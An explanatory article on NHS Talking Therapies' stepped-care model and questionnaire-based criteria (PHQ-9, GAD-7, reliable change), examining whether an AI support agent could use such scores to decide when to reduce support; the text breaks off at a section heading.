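# Stepped-care criteria for reducing support, and whether an AI agent can use them

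## How stepped care works in England's talking therapy services

In stepped care, most people start with the least intensive treatment likely to help them, and staff track their progress and change the intensity if needed. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme of psychological therapy for adults with depression and anxiety disorders, works this way. (Until 2023 it was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, or IAPT, and much of the research still uses that name.) Patients fill in short questionnaires at every session, and the scores help staff decide whether to give more treatment, less, or none. Many people now also talk to AI systems about their problems, and it is unclear how much support such a system should give, or when it should give less.

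### The shortage behind the model

In the early 2000s, the great majority of people in Britain who might have benefited from psychological therapy got no treatment, because there were nowhere near enough trained therapists to give everyone a normal course. In the NHS, a normal course of face-to-face therapy took about eight to sixteen sessions of 50 minutes. It was often cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps the patient change the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going. Some other formats needed less staff time, such as self-help books, computer programs and groups. Self-help with some guidance from a practitioner might take an hour or two of staff time per patient, compared with about sixteen hours for a long course.

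Stepped care organises these formats by two principles. The first is least burden, which means that patients should start with the least demanding treatment that is still likely to help them significantly. Burden can mean money, travel or time off work. In a public service that is short of therapists, it tends to mean therapist hours, but a treatment that takes few therapist hours may still feel demanding to the person doing the exercises alone at home.

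The second principle is self-correction. The first treatment will fail some people, so the service has to measure everyone's progress systematically and change the treatment when it isn't working. Without that, the principle of least burden would just mean giving people less treatment. Self-correction also makes the service responsible for noticing when a patient drifts away, and staff can't simply blame the patient's lack of motivation. Early proponents mainly had in mind moving people who had not gained enough from lighter treatment to heavier treatment.

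Someone then has to decide what counts as gaining too little from a treatment. A questionnaire threshold is cheap and works the same way for everybody. An experienced clinician might notice more, but the system is trying to save clinicians' time. Either method will send some people to therapy they don't need and leave others on a treatment that isn't helping them. How much each mistake matters depends partly on what the next step costs.

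The savings were initially an assumption. They depended on brief treatment working about as well as long treatment for a large share of patients, and on patients and therapists accepting it. Researchers had settled neither point when two pilot projects started in 2006. The national programme followed in 2008 and has since trained and employed more than 10,000 new therapists and practitioners, so it also addressed the shortage by adding staff.

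### From referral to discharge

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last revised in March 2024) sets out what should happen when, for example, a bus driver has slept badly and felt low for three months.

He can refer himself, or his GP, a hospital team or a local charity can refer him. Before he speaks to anyone, he may use a "digital front door", an online tool that collects information about his problems. The government reported rapid adoption of these tools, which use AI, in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*. The gains so far look modest. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2026) summarises a study of one such tool, Limbic Access, whose introduction coincided with a rise in recovery rates from 47.1% to 48.9%.

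NHS England requires a trained clinician, not the tool, to decide what is wrong with him. The clinician asks about his symptoms and history, what he wants from treatment, and anything in his life that may be keeping the problem going, such as debt, drinking or a bad relationship. The clinician should screen him for every condition the programme treats, because mental health staff are fairly good at spotting depression but often miss an anxiety disorder underneath it. They also agree a safety plan together, however low the risk appears. Some people leave the stepped-care route at this point because they need a specialist service. These include anyone with clear plans to end their life and, generally, anyone whose main problem is psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder.

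The bus driver turns out to have less severe depression, so he starts on the low step. A psychological wellbeing practitioner, trained in brief treatments of this kind, takes him through guided self-help, in which he works between appointments on CBT-based material matched to his problem. He could instead join a group or a structured exercise programme. People with PTSD, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression go straight to high-intensity therapy, though NHS England lists a few low-intensity options for more severe depression.

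Before each session the patient fills in questionnaires, often through a link in a text message, and he and the practitioner can look at a graph of his scores together. The practitioner meets a supervisor every week, and they start from the patients' scores. Over several weeks they should discuss the whole caseload, including the people who are doing well. The service also holds scheduled reviews, at which it may step the patient up, step him down to something lighter, or step him out to another treatment or none.

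If he still scores in the clinical range after guided self-help, he should get at least one full course of high-intensity treatment within the same episode of care. A therapist would then treat him with CBT, interpersonal psychotherapy, counselling or one of several other therapies, and he would have some choice in which. NHS England tells services never to cap the number of sessions arbitrarily. If guided self-help has worked and his scores have fallen, the service discharges him.

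NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) records 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, 1.17 million that reached a service, and 674,683 that completed a course of treatment. These totals count referrals, not people, and do not all cover the same group of referrals. The average course was 8.6 sessions. The recovery rate was 50.1%, where recovery means starting above the clinical cut-off on at least one of two paired questionnaires and finishing below it on both. Roughly half of courses therefore end with the patient still in the clinical range on at least one measure, so many patients, but not all, improve enough to raise the question of reducing support.

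Therapy is also still in short supply. The NHS estimates that 9.4 million adults in England, around one in five, have a common mental health condition, according to *NHS talking therapies to reach more people suffering anxiety*, a report of a health service campaign by the trade body HEFMA. For every fourteen of these adults, roughly one course of therapy is completed each year. Many of them will not want or need therapy, but the gap is still very wide.

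### The questionnaires

The PHQ-9, short for Patient Health Questionnaire, measures depression. It asks how often nine problems have bothered the person over the past two weeks:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down or hopeless
- sleeping badly or too much
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
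- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", and the total runs from 0 to 27. Suppose the bus driver sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day, which gives him 6 points. He has low mood, loss of interest and poor concentration on more than half the days, which adds 6. He has eaten badly and felt like a failure on several days, which adds 2. His total is 14, above the clinical cut-off of 10. Patients whose main problem was depression averaged 17.2 in 2022-23, so he is a little better off than the typical patient.

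A service must act on a worrying answer to the last item, but NHS England warns clinicians not to rely on it to judge suicide risk. Among people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services, staff had rated four out of five as "low risk" at their most recent contact. A zero on the item is therefore weak evidence that someone is safe, so everyone gets a safety plan.

The GAD-7 is the equivalent questionnaire for anxiety. Its seven items include nervousness, worry the person can't stop, trouble relaxing, irritability and a fear that something awful might happen. Like the PHQ-9, it covers a two-week period and uses 0 to 3 scoring for each item, giving a total from 0 to 21. It was designed for generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry about many things, but the programme uses it as the default measure for all kinds of anxiety. It suits some of them poorly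 because it has no items on flashbacks, compulsions or the situations a person avoids. Someone with severe social anxiety who has stopped going anywhere can score below the cut-off because they no longer encounter what they fear. For such conditions, clinicians add a questionnaire written for the disorder.

The Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) measures how far a person's problem interferes with five areas of life: work, running a home, social leisure, time alone on activities such as hobbies, and close relationships. Patients rate each area from 0 to 8, for a total of up to 40, and higher scores mean more interference. Disability usually falls as symptoms ease, but not always. The bus driver might be sleeping and eating normally again and still be off work. NHS England therefore asks clinicians to watch the WSAS alongside the symptom scores, so that people finish treatment with as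 little disability as possible.

The programme collects scores at every session so that patients who leave early still have a recent score. Earlier services mostly aimed to measure people at the start and end of treatment, but many patients stopped coming before the planned end and had no final score. Those patients had tended to do worse than the rest, so the services looked better than they were. The programme now has outcome data for 98.5% of the people who have a course of treatment.

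### AI systems that people use for support

A support agent is an AI system that people talk to for emotional support, whether or not its developer built it for that. Wysa and Woebot are apps made for mental health, while Replika and Character.AI offer companions and characters to talk to. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, and they seem to account for most of this use. The Independent's *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health* reports a poll of 2,000 people for the charity Mental Health UK. In the poll, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, and 66% of those had used a general-purpose one. Almost a quarter gave long NHS waits as a reason.

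Other surveys give lower or higher figures, depending on the respondents and the questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports 31%, but only among people who use such systems at least weekly, and its category includes asking for help with important decisions as well as talking through relationship problems.

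Young people are more likely to use chatbots for mental health support, and their use is growing fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 did so in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year before. About the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had used chatbots this way, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) covers a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had turned to a chatbot for mental health support at some point and 27% had done so in the past month. The recent users were about twice as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. They were also more likely to have talked to friends and family, but no more likely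 to have seen a professional.

A one-time survey can't show whether low mood leads people to use chatbots or chatbot use worsens their mood. Either way, many chatbot users would score in the range that NHS Talking Therapies treats, and some of them have no clinician monitoring them.

The 36 studies that Ni and Jia reviewed, none later than January 2024, mainly used AI for support, monitoring and self-management, and seldom as a treatment on its own. In its November 2026 briefing, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, the charity Centre for Mental Health found established evidence for tools that work alongside human support, where a clinician or support worker has already identified the need. It called for urgent research on general-purpose chatbots. NHS Talking Therapies delivers 7% of its treatments through digital tools, according to the parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament,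 but those tools have gone through official checks and are part of the route that the bus driver followed.

An agent could easily ask the PHQ-9's nine questions, add up the answers and compare the total with last week's. In the clinic, though, a clinician has also assessed the person, a supervisor reviews the case, and treatment ends after about nine sessions. A support agent typically works without a clinician, a supervisor or a planned end, and it is available at any hour for as long as the person keeps coming back. The question is whether it could use such scores to decide when to do less for someone who seems better and when to carry on.

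## What a PHQ-9 score shows, and what changes when an agent collects it

A single PHQ-9 total places a person in one of five bands: minimal symptoms (0 to 4), mild (5 to 9), moderate (10 to 14), moderately severe (15 to 19) or severe (20 to 27). To decide whether someone has got better, a service needs at least two totals and a rule for comparing them. NHS Talking Therapies has several such rules, and a patient can meet one but not another, so it matters which one an agent would use.

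### Caseness, recovery and reliable improvement

Caseness means scoring at or above the clinical cut-off, which is 10 on the PHQ-9 and 8 on the GAD-7. It describes one moment.

NHS England counts people as recovered if they score at or above the cut-off (known as caseness) on at least one of two measures at the start of treatment and below the cut-off on both at the end. One measure is the PHQ-9. The other is the GAD-7 or, for conditions such as social anxiety disorder, the questionnaire specific to that condition. People who start below both cut-offs cannot meet this definition, so NHS England leaves them out of its recovery rates. It counts anyone without a final score as not recovered.

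A patient shows reliable improvement if their PHQ-9 score falls by at least 6 points or their GAD-7 score falls by at least 4, and neither score rises by that much. These changes are larger than measurement error would plausibly produce, and they count whatever the patient's final scores are. Reliable deterioration requires at least one score to rise by the same amount and neither to fall by it. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

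Take three patients who each score 5 on the GAD-7 at both ends of treatment, so that only depression matters:

| PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 at end | Fall | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 22 | 14 | 8 | No | Yes | No |

The patient who went from 11 to 9 may have changed only one answer, from sleeping badly "nearly every day" to "several days". The patient whose score fell from 22 to 14 has almost certainly improved but still has moderate depression. About one in two people who finish a course of treatment recover and about two in three improve reliably, so it is common to improve reliably without recovering.

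A rise in anxiety can change the result. If the first patient's GAD-7 score had risen from 5 to 9 while her PHQ-9 score halved, she would meet none of the definitions. The 4-point rise would rule out reliable improvement, and a score of 9 would put her over the anxiety cut-off.

Recoveries without reliable improvement come mostly from people who started near the cut-off. Anyone who starts at 15 or more and finishes at 9 or less has fallen by at least 6 points, which counts as reliable improvement. For people who start below 15, the 6-point rule is stricter than the cut-off. The bus driver who started at 14 would count as recovered at 9 but would need to reach 8 for reliable recovery, and someone who started at 10 would need to reach 4. If an agent reduced support whenever a score fell below 10, it would require the least improvement from people who started near the cut-off, and only a one-point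 drop from someone who started at 10.

### Where the six points come from

A person who feels the same on Monday and Wednesday may still give slightly different answers. The reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in its usual form in 1991, estimates how large a difference this noise alone could produce.

The calculation treats each observed score as a true level plus random error. It needs two numbers. One is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread across a group. The other is the retest reliability (r), which is the correlation between two sets of totals when the same people answer twice within a short time. If r were 1, there would be no noise. Otherwise a share of the variance equal to 1 − r is error, and the typical size of the error in one score, known as the standard error of measurement, is:

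SD × √(1 − r)

A change score is one noisy number minus another. When two errors are independent their variances add, so the error in the difference is larger than the error in either score by a factor of √2. That makes it SD × √(2(1 − r)). In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the threshold for reliable change is:

1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams, who published the PHQ-9 in 2001, reported a retest reliability of 0.84 over 48 hours, as quoted in *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students*, a later study. If the standard deviation is 5.5, an illustrative value, the standard error of measurement is 5.5 × √0.16, or 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then about 3.1 points, and 1.96 times that is 6.1, close to the 6 points the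 programme uses. If someone's true level had not changed, measurement error would produce a fall this large about once in 40 comparisons.

By the same arithmetic, a single score near the cut-off is weak evidence of which side the true level is on. With a standard error of 2.2, a score of 9 is compatible with a true level from about 5 to about 13. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring more than one low score.

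The six-point threshold is also imprecise. *Charting the course of depression care*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight retest studies with 1,208 participants and found a reliability of 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.90. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. With the standard deviation held at 5.5, a reliability of 0.90 gives a threshold of 4.8 points, and a reliability of 0.74 gives 7.8. The threshold would also be higher in a group with more varied scores.

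Asking more often reduces noise less than the number of scores suggests, because the periods they cover overlap. Each PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so two completed a week apart share seven days, and two completed on consecutive days share thirteen. An agent could therefore collect a score every day and learn very little from each new one.

### Regression to the mean

The reliable change formula treats a score as equally likely to rise or fall when nothing has changed. For people who have just asked for help, a fall is more likely. Symptoms fluctuate and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have moved back towards their usual level anyway. An unusually high total also probably contains some upward error, which won't recur at the next reading. Statisticians call the combined effect regression to the mean.

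Suppose a large group averages 10 on the PHQ-9, with the same spread and reliability as before. Those who score 20 would average 10 + 0.84 × 10, or 18.4, if they answered again two days later. That is a fall of 1.6 points with no change in how anyone feels. About one in 15 of them would pass the threshold for reliable improvement, compared with the one in 40 that the formula implies. Over several months, moods change and the correlation between scores drops. If it dropped to 0.5, the same people would average 15, a 5-point improvement not caused by treatment.

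*The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression*, a report of a fully remote trial, cautions that the improvement among participants who started with PHQ-9 scores between 5 and 10 could have been regression to the mean, because mild low mood often lifts without help. The report describes this as much less likely for people who started at 15 or above, who seldom improve without help.

An agent is probably more likely than a clinic to take its first score when someone is at their worst. A patient waits days or weeks for a first appointment and may have passed the worst by then, while someone can open a chat an hour after a breakup. If the agent took its first score then, almost any later score would look like progress. The person may well feel better, but the lower score would be weak evidence that the agent's support had helped and a poor guide to the risk of relapse.

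### What a low score can miss

A total score doesn't show which symptoms produced it. One person might sleep badly, feel tired and have no appetite nearly every day, while another feels hopeless, feels like a failure and thinks about being better off dead nearly every day. Both score 9, which is below caseness.

The cut-off also misses some people who have depression. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, cite meta-analyses in which a score of 10 or more identified 77% to 88% of people with depression, so 12% to 23% would score 9 or less.

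The definitions also leave out disability. If the bus driver's PHQ-9 score fell from 14 to 6 while he was still off work, he would count as reliably recovered, whatever his WSAS score. NHS England nevertheless advises that treatment may need to continue in such cases, with further sessions on everyday functioning, or joint work with an employment adviser if the patient wants to return to work. An agent that had only his PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores would have no grounds for continuing treatment.

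Depression and anxiety scores can also fall before the main problem has gone. NHS England describes a trial of psychological treatment for social anxiety disorder in which most patients had recovered on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 by the middle of therapy. It took the full course to produce a high recovery rate on the Social Phobia Inventory, which measures social anxiety itself, and a marked fall in disability. A therapist who looked only at the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 would have been tempted to discharge these patients halfway through.

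The measures for depression, anxiety disorders and related conditions each have their own thresholds:

| Main problem | Measure | Cut-off | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | PHQ-9 | 10 | 6 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | GAD-7 | 8 | 4 |
| Social anxiety disorder | Social Phobia Inventory | 19 | 10 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 | 32 | 10 |
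| Panic disorder | Panic Disorder Severity Scale | 8 | 5 |
| Agoraphobia | Mobility Inventory | 2.3 per item | 0.73 per item |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Obsessive-Compulsive Inventory | 40 | 32 |
| Health anxiety | Health Anxiety Inventory | 18 | 4 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Body Image Questionnaire | 40 | 10 |

Even the right questionnaire needs interpretation. A patient with PTSD may report fewer intrusive memories because therapy is working or because she now avoids everything that reminds her of the trauma. NHS England tells clinicians to compare the items on memories with the items on avoidance, and to spend the next few sessions on avoidance if that explains the fall. In the programme's national data, patients with PTSD, social anxiety, panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder do better when their therapists use the measure specific to their condition. Those therapists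 may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that using the questionnaire improves outcomes. Someone also has to identify the main problem before choosing a measure. In the clinic an assessor does this, and without one an agent would probably fall back on the two general questionnaires.

A low score could be most dangerously misleading about suicide risk. Standardised questions, including the last item of the PHQ-9, predict suicide poorly, so NHS England tells clinicians to stop sorting people into low, medium and high risk and not to base treatment decisions on such questions alone. An agent that reduced support partly because a user had answered "not at all" to that item would be doing what clinicians are told to avoid. Services that collect questionnaires remotely also need a system for acting on answers that show any sign of risk or deterioration, even if the patient then misses the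 appointment. Most support agents have no appointments and no staff who would see the answers.

### Giving the questionnaire in chat

The simplest way for an agent to get a score is to ask the nine questions. HopeBot, a research chatbot from University College London, does this in text or speech using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. It chats with the user for up to 20 turns, goes through the PHQ-9 in the standard order, and then gives a summary and some advice. Users answer in their own words. The language model sorts each answer into one of the four standard responses, and ordinary code adds up the total to avoid arithmetic errors by the model. If an answer is unclear, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot offers the standard options and asks again.

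In March and April 2025, Guo and colleagues had 132 adults in the UK and China fill in the ordinary PHQ-9 and then go through it again with HopeBot in the same sitting. The two totals were identical for 59 people (44.7%) and differed by an average of 1.26 points. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.92. HopeBot scored people neither higher nor lower on average. For 95% of participants, the two totals differed by no more than about 4 points, and 37 people (28%) moved into a neighbouring severity band.

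These differences are no larger than the questionnaire's own retest error. Limits of about 4 points either way imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 for the differences, compared with 3.1 from the retest calculation. The chat format therefore seems to add little error, though the comparison somewhat understates that error because people could remember answers they had given less than an hour earlier. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, mostly for incomplete, incoherent or very sparse answers, which an agent in ordinary use would have to handle. Of those who remained, nearly 90% had a degree and about 70% scored below 10.

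Some users may give better answers in conversation. A third of the participants asked HopeBot to explain an item or the scoring, and almost all who asked found the explanation useful. Of the 75 who compared their two results, 53 had more confidence in HopeBot's. A few preferred the plain form because it recorded their first reaction, while the chatbot's prompts made them overthink. These preferences don't show which score was more accurate, because no clinician assessed the participants.

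The study also measured each person on only one day. A decision about reducing support would depend on change over weeks or months, during which users would become familiar with the agent and the questions. If a user filled in a form in January and answered in chat in March, some of the difference between the two scores would come from the format, so it would be better for an agent to use the same format each time.

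### Estimating symptoms from conversation

People get tired of questionnaires, and an agent already has a record of what they said. Several research groups have tried to estimate PHQ-9 scores from text alone. The results depend heavily on what people were talking about.

The most accurate estimates come from clinical interviews. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had a language model pick out features linked to depression from 186 interview transcripts, then used those features to predict each person's PHQ-8 score. The predictions were off by an average of 2.91 points on a scale of 0 to 24. (The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the item on death and self-harm.) But *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) objects that an interview about depression asks about many of the same things as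 the questionnaire, so the model may partly be repeating answers the person has already given. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* lists timing among its limitations, because the questionnaire covers two weeks and a transcript may describe some other period.

Ordinary support conversations are harder. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, studied users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where they all work and hold shares. The users had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate that score from the first week of chat and tested it on 422 users whose conversations it had not trained on. The average error was 3.98 points. Given one user at or above 10 and one below, the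 model ranked them correctly 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (This figure is the area under the curve, or AUC.)

That is good enough to help find people who may need help, but much less reassuring as a basis for reducing support. The model correctly identified 92% of users who scored 10 or more, but only 64% of those who scored below 10. About a third of the users it placed below 10 had actually scored 10 or more, partly because four in five Ash users scored that high. If the model were equally accurate in a group where only a quarter did, about 4% of the people it placed below 10 would be misclassified, but so would more than half of those it placed at 10 or above.

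The model's estimates also bunched towards the middle of the scale. Of 29 users who had scored between 0 and 4, the model put only one in that band, and it overestimated the group's scores by about 6 points. If a user went from severe depression to almost no symptoms, the estimates would probably show a much smaller improvement, and the agent might continue its support for longer than necessary. Tieleman and colleagues note that a 5-point change is generally considered clinically meaningful, but that is barely more than the model's average error. They have not yet tested the model on changes within the same user. Ash users' questionnaire scores were also widely spread, with a standard deviation of 6.37. Given that spread and a reliability of 0.84, even a fall measured by the questionnaire would have to be about 7 points in this group to be reliably distinguished from measurement error.

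Some of the error may be in the questionnaire scores. The researchers had another language model search 750 transcripts for passages that contradicted the user's PHQ-9 answers, such as a complaint about insomnia from someone who had reported no trouble sleeping. It found them in 10.1% of transcripts overall and in 33.3% of those from users who had scored between 0 and 4. Some of these users may have felt worse later in the week. Still, the lowest scores were among the least trustworthy, and they are the scores that would seem to justify reducing support most clearly.

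Results also depend on which model reads the text. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied each to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people accounted for 10.5%. Two raters that each ranked people acceptably well (an AUC of at least 0.70) still disagreed, on average, on which side of the cut-off to place 40% of participants.

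The main reason was that some raters scored everybody higher than other raters did. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, but out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral 80. Small technical choices also mattered. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points. Many of the models were small by current standards. Larger ones ranked people better, but their scores were no better calibrated.

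This is a serious problem for an agent that tracks people over time, because developers replace their models every few months. A user's score could drop from 12 to 7 overnight because of an update, and a threshold rule would then reduce her support. Lin partly corrected the problem by using questionnaire scores from 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold, which raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. A developer could repeat this after every update, but the result would still depend on the choice of rater for about one person in five.

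Lin also found that raters flagged talkative people more often than their questionnaire scores would predict. If the same happened in chat, a user who became withdrawn and typed less might appear to be improving.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 187,093 conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users in the US, UK and Canada who also filled in the PHQ-8. The 195 people who scored 10 or more discussed mental health in 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for everyone else, and had 14.2% of their conversations between 11pm and 5am, compared with 9.7%. They also sought support about twice as often. But when health or mental health came up, ChatGPT pointed them to professional help at almost the same rate as other users (16.9% against 16.0%).

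These differences between groups were far too small to classify individuals. The best prediction from language had an AUC of 0.591, not much better than chance. By the reported figures, it would flag about 280 of the 766 people. Around 95 of those flagged scored 10 or more, and it would miss another 100 who did. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this isn't good enough for screening and that companies shouldn't silently screen people using their private histories.

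Part of the gap between 0.591 and Ash's 0.88 is probably due to differences in method. The ChatGPT study used fairly simple statistics on word use, and it compared long chat histories with a questionnaire about the past two weeks. A modern language model reading only the recent, relevant conversations would probably do better. But people use Ash to talk about how they feel, while most of what they type into ChatGPT is about other things. If someone has spent those two weeks asking for help with spreadsheets, the text may contain no evidence of how they feel, in which case a better model wouldn't help.

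### People who stop answering

An agent that relies on questionnaires will often have no recent score. Across eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, the median participant stayed for 5.5 days. As in clinics, people who are doing worse are more likely to have missing scores. *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from Brighten, a remote study of depression. As Tieleman and colleagues summarise the results, people who were more depressed at the start were more likely to drop out early, and people who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who were.

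An agent can look more helpful than it is if users who improve are more likely to answer the follow-up questionnaire. Suppose 100 users start with a PHQ-9 score of 16, and after two months half have fallen to 8 while the rest haven't changed. If 40 of the improved users respond but only 20 of the others do, two-thirds of the responses will show recovery, compared with half of all users. A developer who used those responses to decide when to taper support would start too early for many people.

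A user who doesn't complete the PHQ-9 may feel well and have other things to do, or may be too low to answer nine questions. An agent could follow the clinics' policy and treat a missing score as no evidence of recovery. It could also carry forward the last score, as NHS services do when a patient leaves early. But those services use that score to record how a finished course of treatment went, and a six-week-old score is a poor guide to what someone needs today.

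The main advantage of inferring PHQ-9 scores from conversation is that it would fill some of these gaps. However, it only works for people who keep talking to the agent, and the model has to be trained on users who completed the questionnaire. Only a minority of Ash users did, and they were not a random sample.

### People who were never above the cut-off

People can only recover clinically if they first meet caseness, meaning they score at or above the cut-off for depression or anxiety, and many people who use AI systems don't. In the ChatGPT study, 571 of the 766 participants (75%) scored below 10 on the PHQ-9. The study didn't measure anxiety, so some of them may have been above that cut-off, but the others could not recover in this sense. An agent that waited for recovery before reducing support would never reduce it for them. If it instead reduced support for everyone who scored below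 10, it would do so for most participants on the first day.

Some of these people can still show reliable improvement. Someone whose score goes from 9 to 3 has improved reliably without ever having been a case. But a PHQ-9 score of 5 or less can't fall by 6 points, so people who start that low can't meet even this definition unless their anxiety falls.

A low score is also little help in working out why someone is talking to the agent. A recently widowed man may score 6 and talk to it every evening because the house is quiet. A student may score 4 and want to rehearse a difficult conversation with her father. Someone with agoraphobia may score below both cut-offs while being unable to leave the house. NHS England warns that such a patient can overcome a severe disability without ever counting as recovered. Talking Therapies can send people elsewhere if they don't have a condition it treats,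 but a general-purpose agent takes anyone. To judge whether someone still needs its support, the agent will have to ask what they originally wanted from it.

### When a good score costs support

In the HopeBot and ChatGPT studies, no support depended on participants' answers. That would change if an agent used the PHQ-9 to decide when to taper support. A user who values the agent and learns that it gives less support to people who score below 10 has a reason to keep their score at 10 or higher.

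This would be easy to do, because each question makes it obvious which answer scores higher, and raising one answer by one step turns a total of 9 into 10. A man who has slept badly on about half the nights this fortnight could hesitate between "several days" and "more than half the days" without lying outright, and it would be natural to choose the answer that keeps the conversations going. Patients in therapy may feel the same temptation, but their clinician has known them for weeks and can ask about a score that doesn't fit.

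Users may also have reasons to hide symptoms. Like many chatbots, HopeBot responds to crisis language with helpline details. A user who finds this alarming or annoying will soon learn which answers trigger it. He might then exaggerate his tiredness to keep his support, but deny his suicidal thoughts to avoid the helpline message. His total would look plausible even though he had scored zero on the question about suicidal thoughts, where his true answer most needed attention. This could affect many people, since 60.6% of the Ash users who completed the PHQ-9 reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm.

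Estimating symptoms from conversation removes the temptation to exaggerate them only while users don't know it is happening. Users who found out might feel they had to sound unhappy to keep the agent's attention, which seems a worse habit to encourage than choosing higher scores on a questionnaire.

The developer also has an interest in how users score. A company that charges a monthly subscription benefits if users always appear to need more support, while one that advertises its results benefits if users appear to recover. Publicly funded clinics face similar pressures. NHS England lists several ways a service could improve its figures without helping patients, such as concentrating on people with milder problems.

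A developer could at least check for misreporting. If scores of 10 and 11 became much more common after users learned of a cut-off at 10, and scores of 8 and 9 became rarer, some users would probably be answering with the rule in mind.

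## What stepping down means and how services decide on it

When a patient's scores have fallen, a service can move them to a lighter treatment, see them less often, refer them elsewhere or close the case. English services have fairly clear rules for increasing treatment and some for ending it. The rules for reducing it are much vaguer, and an AI agent would need them to taper its support.

### Four ways to give less

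Suppose a teacher with more severe depression starts weekly CBT with a PHQ-9 score of 20. After twelve sessions she scores 8, and she and her therapist agree that she no longer needs therapy every week.

The therapist could step her down from CBT to guided self-help with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, who would spend less time with her but still collect her scores at every session. Or the therapist could keep her in CBT, on the same step, but see her less often, every three weeks.

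If her remaining trouble is mostly debt, the service could step her out to a debt adviser. Stepping out can also mean no further treatment, which amounts to discharge.

Discharge means that the service closes the case, often because the patient is well enough, but also when a patient stops attending. Boyd, Baker and Reilly (2019), in *Impact of a progressive stepped care approach*, studied a service in north-east England where clinicians recorded one of five reasons for each discharge: the patient had completed treatment, dropped out, declined treatment, been found unsuitable or been referred elsewhere. The number of discharges therefore doesn't show how many patients were ready to leave.

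The options also differ in how soon anyone would notice that stepping down was a mistake. If the teacher gets worse between spaced-out sessions, her therapist will see it within three weeks and can go back to weekly appointments. If she gets worse in guided self-help, the practitioner will see it, but she may have to wait for a therapist. After discharge, nobody is collecting her scores, so she has to notice the change herself and ask for help again. She can usually return to treatment, but it takes time. In NHS England's figures for 2025-26, 89.1% of people who had a course of treatment got their first appointment within six weeks.

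Most patients can't step down because they are already on the lowest step. According to *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)* (Hill, Kuyken and Richards, 2014), around 30% of patients reached high-intensity therapy, either directly or by stepping up. The rest had guided self-help or something similar, and the only lighter option would have been self-help without a practitioner. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the NHS's clinical guidelines, doesn't recommend that for depression, and patients who got it recovered less often than those who had guidance. So for people like the bus driver, less support means fewer sessions or none.

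Stepping down also usually means changing practitioner, because different staff deliver low-intensity and high-intensity treatment. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for Anxiety and Depression National workforce census* (2025) counted the equivalent of 4,695 full-time low-intensity staff and 6,913 high-intensity staff in March 2024, including trainees. The teacher would have to get to know someone new just as she was getting better. Spacing out her CBT sessions would avoid that, which may make it a more attractive way to reduce her support.

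### What the manual asks for

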